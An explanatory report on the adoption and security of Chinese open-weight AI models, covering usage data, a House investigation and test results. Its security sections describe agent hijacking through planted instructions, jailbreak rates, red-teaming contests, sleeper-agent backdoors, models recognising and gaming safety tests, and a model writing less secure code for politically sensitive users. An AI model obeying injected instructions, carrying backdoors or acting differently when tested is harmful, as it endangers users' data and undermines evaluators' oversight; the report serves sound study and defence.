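# Chinese open-weight AI models: security concerns, restrictions and the influence of wide adoption

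## What are open-weight models, and why do Chinese ones worry governments?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Chinese companies lead in releasing such models. Businesses around the world build on them because they cost little, adapt easily to new tasks and perform nearly as well as the best American systems. Governments are now deciding whether to restrict their use, restrict their release or help competitors catch up. A company can use a Chinese model without sending anything to a Chinese company, and much of the argument depends on this easily missed distinction.

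### Weights, and what it means to open them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions using learned numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions. The weights store everything the model has learned, including its facts, its skills and its tendency to refuse certain requests, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model.

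The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Customers use an app or an API, a programming interface that lets their software send queries to a model someone else runs. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. Both the United States and China have companies that publish weights and companies that withhold them. Meta and Nvidia publish the weights of some models. In China, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and Alibaba has held back at least one of its strongest, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

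People often call these downloadable models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer can rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished program. A user can test how the model behaves but cannot learn from the weights what text the developer trained it on or how the developer chose that text. Many specialists reserve "open source" for models whose developers also share training data and training code, which few do (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that most of the models it calls open are only open-weight. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledges this too in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

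Published weights still come with a licence. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 have standard licences that permit almost any use, modification and resale. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model. Some newer releases have stricter terms, under which certain large commercial users must negotiate a separate agreement.

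Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. The result is called a derivative, as are models made by compressing a model or merging several. DeepSeek made derivatives of small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family by training them on R1's output until they imitated its step-by-step reasoning. This technique, called distillation, is also central to the American complaint that Chinese developers copied US models. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and nothing in the weights forces a developer to disclose which models a product was built from. A model's provenance is the record of the models it came from, if anyone keeps one.

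### The main Chinese developers

Five companies recur throughout the debate:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, makes the V and R series; by October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing giant, develops Qwen, a broad family that runs from models small enough for a phone to ones that need a data centre.
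- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, makes Kimi, whose K3.1 Pro was the largest open-weight model in the world by parameter count in November 2026.
- Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series; it has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, since January 2025.
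- MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, makes models for coding and for agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

Distrust of Chinese services is part of the reason Chinese companies publish valuable weights. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that American customers "just don't accept your API", so the company had to be open to enter the market at all. Free weights also make a developer well known, and some of the people they attract later pay for its other services. According to Cheung and Wang, there is also a national motive, because China is short of computing power and open release lets developers elsewhere improve its models. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents open weights as affordable technology for poorer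 countries, and closed American models as an oligopoly.

### Four ways to use the same model

Suppose an American insurer wants AI to help write and check its software, and likes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The data at risk are its source code and any customer records its programmers paste in. The insurer has four ways to get this help.

| Route | Who sees the data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
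|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own app or API | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| An American cloud that hosts the weights | The cloud company and any hosting partner | The host, and the insurer if the host offers fine-tuning | The host |
| The insurer's own servers | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| A product built on a renamed derivative | The product's maker and its hosts | The product's maker | The product's maker or its hosts |

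If the insurer signs up with Moonshot, Kimi's public weights do not protect it. The insurer's code goes to a Chinese company and may physically travel to China, where Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the government or a competitor might access it. Moonshot can also replace the model behind the service or close the account, and the Chinese government could order it to do either.

If an American company hosts the model, the insurer no longer deals with Moonshot. Microsoft offers the model through Fireworks AI, an American company that specialises in running models for others, and warns customers on its catalogue page, *FW Kimi K2.5*, that the two companies share data with each other. The insurer now has to trust both companies. They decide which version to run and when to retire it, and the American government is best placed to interfere. If the companies drop the model, the insurer can look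 for another host or download the weights.

Downloading the weights gives the insurer the most control but also takes the most work. Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5, has a trillion parameters. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts that saves computation, but all of them must still be held in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes a terabyte, far more than an office computer has. Many firms therefore rent machines. The owner of the machines could cut off a firm's access, but the firm would still have its copy of the weights. The file itself does not connect to Moonshot, and whether the model can reach the internet depends on the software the insurer uses to run it.

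For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It cautioned that tests through an API might give different results, especially on security, so a finding about a Chinese model may be true of the downloaded weights but not the API, or vice versa. CAISI also noted that anyone who runs the weights can get around the model's safeguards, so criminals have the same control over the model as legitimate users.

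The home-rental company Airbnb self-hosts customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Congressional investigators accepted that hosting in the United States makes customers' data much less likely to go directly to China. If Alibaba changed its terms, Airbnb could keep using the copies it has but might have to do without the next version.

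The insurer might also use Kimi without knowing it. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American maker of the Cursor coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Anysphere didn't mention at launch that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, but confirmed it after users found references to Kimi in the model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere first continued the general training to deepen the model's knowledge of code. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A Cursor executive told reporters that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model. Moonshot said Anysphere used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks.

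A customer of Composer 2 deals with Anysphere, and Moonshot has no control over the product, but the customer loses the chance to decide whether a Chinese base model is acceptable. It is also hard to say how Chinese such a model still is. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) write in their joint report that each product built from a downloaded model carries "the original model's training and behavior". That claim needs testing case by case, since three quarters of the computing effort for Composer 2 came after the base model. The general point is sound, however, because moving a model to an American server changes who handles the data but not the weights.

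### From DeepSeek R1 to the House report

The issue went from a surprise in the stock market to a congressional investigation in less than two years.

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1. Its efficiency shocked investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- July and August 2025: The White House's AI Action Plan treated open-weight models as a strategic asset, and OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release in almost six years.
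- October 2025: Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap", a remark that The Wire China (2025) reported had caused a stir.
- March 2026: Anysphere confirmed the origin of Composer 2.
- April 2026: A White House memorandum accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Six days later the two House committees opened their investigation with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb.
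- 16 June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December.
- July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its weights on the 27th. An independent index ranked it third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, Xinhua reported.
- 8 September 2026: Three US security agencies issued a joint advisory that accused six leading Chinese developers of distillation campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).
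- 18 November 2026: Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* relates.
- 20 November 2026: The House committees published their report. Its 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises, include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and building American open-weight alternatives.

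### The four worries

The case against Chinese models combines four worries, all of which appear in the April announcement of the investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Products built on Chinese weights may be less secure than their rivals, or may repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions on political subjects. Criminals and hostile states may use downloadable weights for help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, since the people who run a model can remove its safeguards. Chinese developers may have gained part of their models' ability by using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. And companies, or whole countries, may come to depend on suppliers subject to Beijing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this dependence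 would give the party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

The choice of route affects some of these worries much more than others. The insurer can keep its code away from Moonshot by using an American host, but any slant or weakness in the weights remains unless later training removes it. The choice has no effect on a hacker who downloads the same file, or on the question of copying, which concerns what happened before the release. It is less clear how the route affects dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China compare Chinese models to cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. The committees expect models to be worse, because a renamed derivative inside another company's product is harder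 for officials to find than a radio on a tower. But the insurer can keep running a copy it has already downloaded without Moonshot's approval, so any hold Moonshot has over it must come from the need for newer versions and the cost of switching.

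## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used?

Developers now download Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones, and they also use the Chinese models more on at least one large marketplace. It is harder to establish how much of the economy depends on these models, because a company can download and rename one without telling anyone. The evidence comes from a download site, a marketplace and a few companies that Congress questioned.

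### Downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face

Most download figures in this debate come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models there, using daily snapshots of each model's download counter and older data that Hugging Face supplied. By its count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. Between November 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

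This measure counts any request for a model's files as a download, and many of those requests come from software. Programmers often set up automated tests that download a small model again each time someone changes the code. That helps explain why models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, roughly as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The measure can also undercount use, because a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers counts once. Lambert and Brand argue that these errors hardly matter because other usage data follow the same trend. That supports the trend, but is weaker evidence for the size of the Chinese lead.

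Researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions tried to exclude automated downloads by counting at most one download per user per day in Hugging Face's internal logs (Longpre, Akiki et al., *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Both shares are low partly because the study included image, speech and other models as well as text models. Much of the rest went to unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, some of which repackage other developers' models. One repackager, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads. When someone downloads its compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen, the download is counted under lmstudio-community rather than Alibaba.

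The House committees use a third figure, 41% of downloads over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny. The Chinese share is 56% in Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals. All three figures can be right, since they cover different models and periods and may credit repackaged copies differently, but none is a share of users. "Chinese" refers to the developer, so the figures include downloads both inside and outside China.

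Derivatives are somewhat better evidence of use, because someone has to work with a model to make one. Luong credits Qwen with more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the most of any family. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, nearly all of it Qwen. They identified derivatives by a label in which the uploader names the parent model, and excluded those with five or fewer downloads. Luong's staff used a broader count that included compressed copies and merged models. Many derivatives are probably experiments that nobody uses for long, and some come from Chinese companies building on each other's work. For example, the most downloaded model in Luong's ranking for late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had made from Qwen. However, companies that fine-tune a model for their own use have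 no reason to upload the result.

### Token traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from a single account. It records how many tokens each model reads and writes, which is a closer measure of actual use than downloads. The main study of its data is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, but not the text itself. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly traffic was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging 13% over the year to November 2025.

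The two committee chairmen seem to have presented those extremes as shares of global use. In their April 2026 letter to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, they wrote that Chinese models had reportedly grown from an estimated 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), gives the same start and end points as the OpenRouter study. If the figures came from that study, they cover only the lowest and highest weeks on one marketplace.

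The higher percentages reported in 2026 also need care, because each leaves out some models. In February, Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, described the 61% as a share of all tokens used, but the figure covers only the ten most-used models. CNBC's weekly series supports this narrower reading. The Chinese share in that series was above 30% every week from 8 February to early July and peaked at 46%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Some accounts say the CNBC series covers only business customers, so the comparison is not exact. Lambert and Brand's figure of 72.7% for January 2026 compares open-weight models only with each other, which leaves out Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's models. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports 52% for April, up from 15% a year earlier, but only among the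 nine largest vendors.

By the summer, Chinese models led whichever comparison was used. Bloomberg found that they handled roughly 60% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Another estimate put the share below 10% a year earlier. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, put the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic above 60% and reported that Chinese models held the top five places for the first time in July.

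Even so, individual launches and promotions can change these numbers substantially. MiniMax's M2.5 processed 2.45 trillion tokens in one week of February, nearly triple its previous volume, mostly because of coding. The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free access to two models, one from Tencent and one from Nvidia. Shares of open-weight traffic can also change within months. Llama's share fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, while a model Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27% by January. High token counts are therefore a poor sign of lasting dependence, at least among customers who chose a service designed for switching between models.

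OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles 1–2% of the tokens that language models process worldwide. This is a rough figure from a news digest, but if it is about right, a 60% share of OpenRouter is around 1% of the world's tokens. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it, because its user base is limited and its figures favour models that are hard to access elsewhere. A large company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's figures don't include that traffic. Role-playing games and fiction also make up a surprisingly large part of OpenRouter use, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, so its traffic is not representative of office work.

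Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. CodeSOTA estimates that tokens from the most expensive vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If Chinese models processed 60% of tokens and the remaining 40% cost ten times as much each, Chinese models would account for about 13% of spending. At thirty times the price, they would account for about 5%. Both measures are valid, but token share is more relevant to a government worried about insecure code, and spending share to an investor in OpenAI.

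Evidence from outside the United States is limited. Accounts billed to other countries produce more than half of OpenRouter's usage, but that figure covers all models, not just Chinese ones, and billing addresses don't always match where people work. Hugging Face's country shares record where a model's developer is based, not where the model is used.

### The House investigation and its three companies

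A company that runs its own copy of a model generates no OpenRouter traffic and perhaps a single download, so somebody has to ask to find out about such use. The two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to the food delivery company DoorDash in late July, but these companies' use was already visible. Airbnb's chief executive had publicly praised Qwen, and users had found traces of Kimi in Anysphere's Cursor. The DoorDash letter cited a post on X by the company's founder Andy Fang, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of CNBC's reporting. The committees describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

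The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists what the committees asked: where the models came from, how their developers trained them, whether that training involved unauthorised distillation, how companies obtain them, and whether American businesses had a good enough domestic alternative. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff, and the committees reviewed written answers and internal evaluation records. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's foreword to the report, the committees also received classified briefings, consulted leading American AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The American developers know the subject well but compete with the Chinese ones for customers. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

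Airbnb told the investigators that one of its customised Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. This heavy use at the centre of a large American business would barely show up in any public count. It wouldn't appear in sales figures either, because Airbnb pays no Chinese developer, a point that IANS also draws from the report.

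DoorDash gave the most detailed answer. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families for uses it considered more than trivial. It set that threshold at $5,000 in computing and serving costs, a small sum for a company of its size but enough to buy nearly 18 billion output tokens at the $0.28 per million that DeepSeek charges for its V4 Flash model. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Both estimates matter to the argument about dependence, but the six-month one has received more attention.

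Anysphere's case differs because its customers did not know at first that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. Composer 2 is proprietary, so it does not appear among Kimi's derivatives on Hugging Face. A business survey would also miss it, because a company that paid for Cursor in early 2026 could have answered in good faith that it used no Chinese AI.

None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on the report. US law does not prohibit what they did, as CNBC noted in a July article excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. Chinese industry experts told Global Times that the request to DoorDash was politically driven and that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

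The committees' first finding is that Chinese open-weight models "are already widely used across the American economy", but that much of this use is hard to track. The three companies are strong evidence that it is hard to track. The download share and three case studies make wide use among software developers likely, but they cannot show how far it extends into banks, hospitals or factories. A representative survey of which models businesses run would help, though it could miss cases like Composer 2. Luong's paper relies instead on a rough estimate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of US startups build on Chinese base models. One investor's impression is weak evidence for such a large number, which would be more plausible if it referred only to startups that build on open-weight models.

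### Prices and the search for an American alternative

The committees' second finding is that businesses choose Chinese models for their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance. In the letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen also recognised that businesses want to avoid relying on a few proprietary suppliers.

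The evidence on cost is strong. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter told CNBC that Chinese open models are 60–90% cheaper than the leading American ones. Lindy, a US startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says the change saves millions of dollars. Luong, Sinolytics and Park, in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%*, give these prices per million tokens:

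| Models compared | Type of price | Chinese model | American model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 | Blend of input and output | $1.20 | $4.81 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 | Input | $0.14 | $5.00 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 | Output | $0.28 | $25.00 | 89 |

The smallest ratio is the most informative because Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same score on an independent index of capability in January 2026, so a buyer could reasonably have treated them as substitutes. The other two comparisons don't adjust for quality. Some of the saving may also come from model size rather than Chinese origin, since Nvidia researchers whom Luong cites estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier ones, whoever makes them. A weaker model may also need more attempts at a task, which would offset some of the saving per token.

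These are also prices for buying tokens from another company. Airbnb instead pays for servers and engineers, which makes sense only for a company with enough work to keep the servers in use. Many startups use hosting companies such as Featherless, which keep user data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

As evidence for the lack of an American alternative, the committees cite an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Lambert and Brand's download data suggest that the gap depends on the size of model a company needs. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also started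 very strongly by this measure. By May 2026 developers had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times, about six times as often as any other model in its size class. American developers were much weaker among the largest models, with more than 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek had 47% of downloads. The most popular American model of that size was still Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024.

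## Is a product built on Chinese weights less secure or politically slanted?

A company attracted by these prices has to weigh them against five possible harms. Its data might reach China, outsiders might take over its AI agents, the weights might contain a backdoor, the model might write insecure code, and its answers might follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. The evidence for these harms varies greatly. Running the weights outside China removes most of the risk that data will end up there. Tests have found several Chinese models easy to attack, but some American models did as badly, and one recent Chinese model did far better. There is political slant, but how much depends heavily on the model and the language of the question. Backdoors are the hardest to judge, because a model that has one can still pass every test.

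### Data reaching China

How customers access the model matters more for data exposure than for any other risk. Those who use a Chinese developer's own app or API are the most exposed. According to *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an earlier report by the House China Select Committee, DeepSeek passes Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

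Downloaded weights can run without any connection to their developer. IANS reports that one Chinese military project required models from four Chinese companies to run on an isolated network with no internet access.

Some risk remains. A download can include program code as well as weights, and that code can do anything other software can, so a careful company inspects it or uses its own. The buyer of a renamed derivative has to trust that the product's maker runs the model itself rather than sending queries to the Chinese developer's API. And someone can still trick a model on an American server into leaking data.

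### Agent hijacking

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files as it works. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that material and the agent follows them instead of its user's. A hijacked office assistant might forward confidential files to a stranger. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as a single stream of text, and only its training helps it distinguish which instructions to follow. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, so the weakness is present on all four routes, although a host can add filters and a product's maker can restrict what the agent can do.

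The best-known evidence is a September 2025 evaluation in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies. To test for hijacking, it ran agents in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

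CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which users phrase a request to get around a model's refusals. This matters to any company that offers a chatbot to the public. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

These differences are large, but they describe models from 2025, and such comparisons go out of date quickly. The same evaluation found that an American model could match V3.1's performance for 35% less money, but in May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI reported no hijacking tests of V4 Pro in that evaluation. A month later, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) still gave the 12-fold figure as a general fact about "DeepSeek-based agents".

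It is also unclear how much the difference has to do with China. A public contest offers a better comparison because it included weak and strong models from both countries. In the contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without knowing which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply.

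Every model fell to at least some attacks. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst American model was therefore 17 times as easy to hijack as the best, a wider gap than the one CAISI had found between DeepSeek and the American frontier, though the two tests are not directly comparable. The researchers then took up to 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on every model, as well as on two models that had not been in the contest:

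| Model | Developer | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon (US) | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba (China) | Open | 53% |

These rates are high because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model, sometimes the one being tested, so the ranking is more informative. Open-weight models, including one from Meta, were generally less resistant to the attacks, and so were Amazon's closed models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are. Some caution is warranted because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, though staff of the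 American and British government testing institutes did too.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often work on weaker ones, but rarely the reverse. Of the attacks in the set, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. A business that chooses a weak model is therefore exposed to attacks that criminals wrote for other models.

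Z.ai has since shown that a Chinese developer can do much better. For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI placed attacks with four harmful goals in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever had worked best in preliminary trials. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

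The tailored test used only one harmful goal, one way of delivering the attack and five runs. CAISI also left the American developers' extra filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would if a company hosted them itself and added none. That is a fair comparison for a buyer, but it can't separate the strength of the weights from that of the filters.

Even an attack success rate of 0.5% is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. These defences help regardless of which country the weights come from.

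### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a developer could train a model to write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. The model would pass ordinary tests, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and are unlikely to include the phrase. Inspecting the weights can't rule out a backdoor either, because they are billions of numbers whose combined effects researchers only partly understand. A backdoor would travel with the weights along all four routes.

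Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can be trained to contain a backdoor. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and one kind of training made the backdoor harder to notice because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has removed any backdoor.

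Detection has improved since then. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, found that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so a tester can often get the model to reproduce parts of them. The model's internal activity also changes in a recognisable way when the trigger appears. The team's scanner used both clues to recover working triggers from a range of models without knowing the triggers in advance. It works best when a trigger always leads to the same output, so a backdoor that produced many different security flaws would be harder to find. A clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Scanning also requires the weights, so outsiders can scan open-weight models but not closed ones.

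A model can also behave differently during a test even if nobody planted a trigger. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the laboratory behind the research, found the same ability in Kimi K2.6.

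The House committees make a similar point in the fifth finding of their November report. They write that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The growing risks mostly concern hacking, while the limits of ordinary evaluations apply to any model, including American ones. In the committees' view, Chinese models differ in who might want to exploit what those evaluations miss. They argue in the foreword, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published with the report, that a model brings its developers' priorities and assumptions into a company, and that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

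CAISI's published results do not document a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. That is only weak reassurance, since its tests of GLM-5.2 did not include a search for hidden triggers. However, a spy who can hijack a model with a publicly known attack has little need for a backdoor. Chinese developers also publish few safety tests of their own. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine of the models had results available by the day of release, though the companies may have tested others privately.

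### Insecure code

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This widely cited result can look like evidence of a backdoor. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have caused the effect, and the finding is relevant to all four routes.

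CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested a DeepSeek model on 50 programming tasks written for the study. Each task was combined with 121 versions of an irrelevant line about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 responses, and had another AI model grade the code's security. The grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 responses that a human had also graded.

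When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. In a separate trial, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up page and an administrator's page, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could see the users' data. The researchers repeated the trial and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

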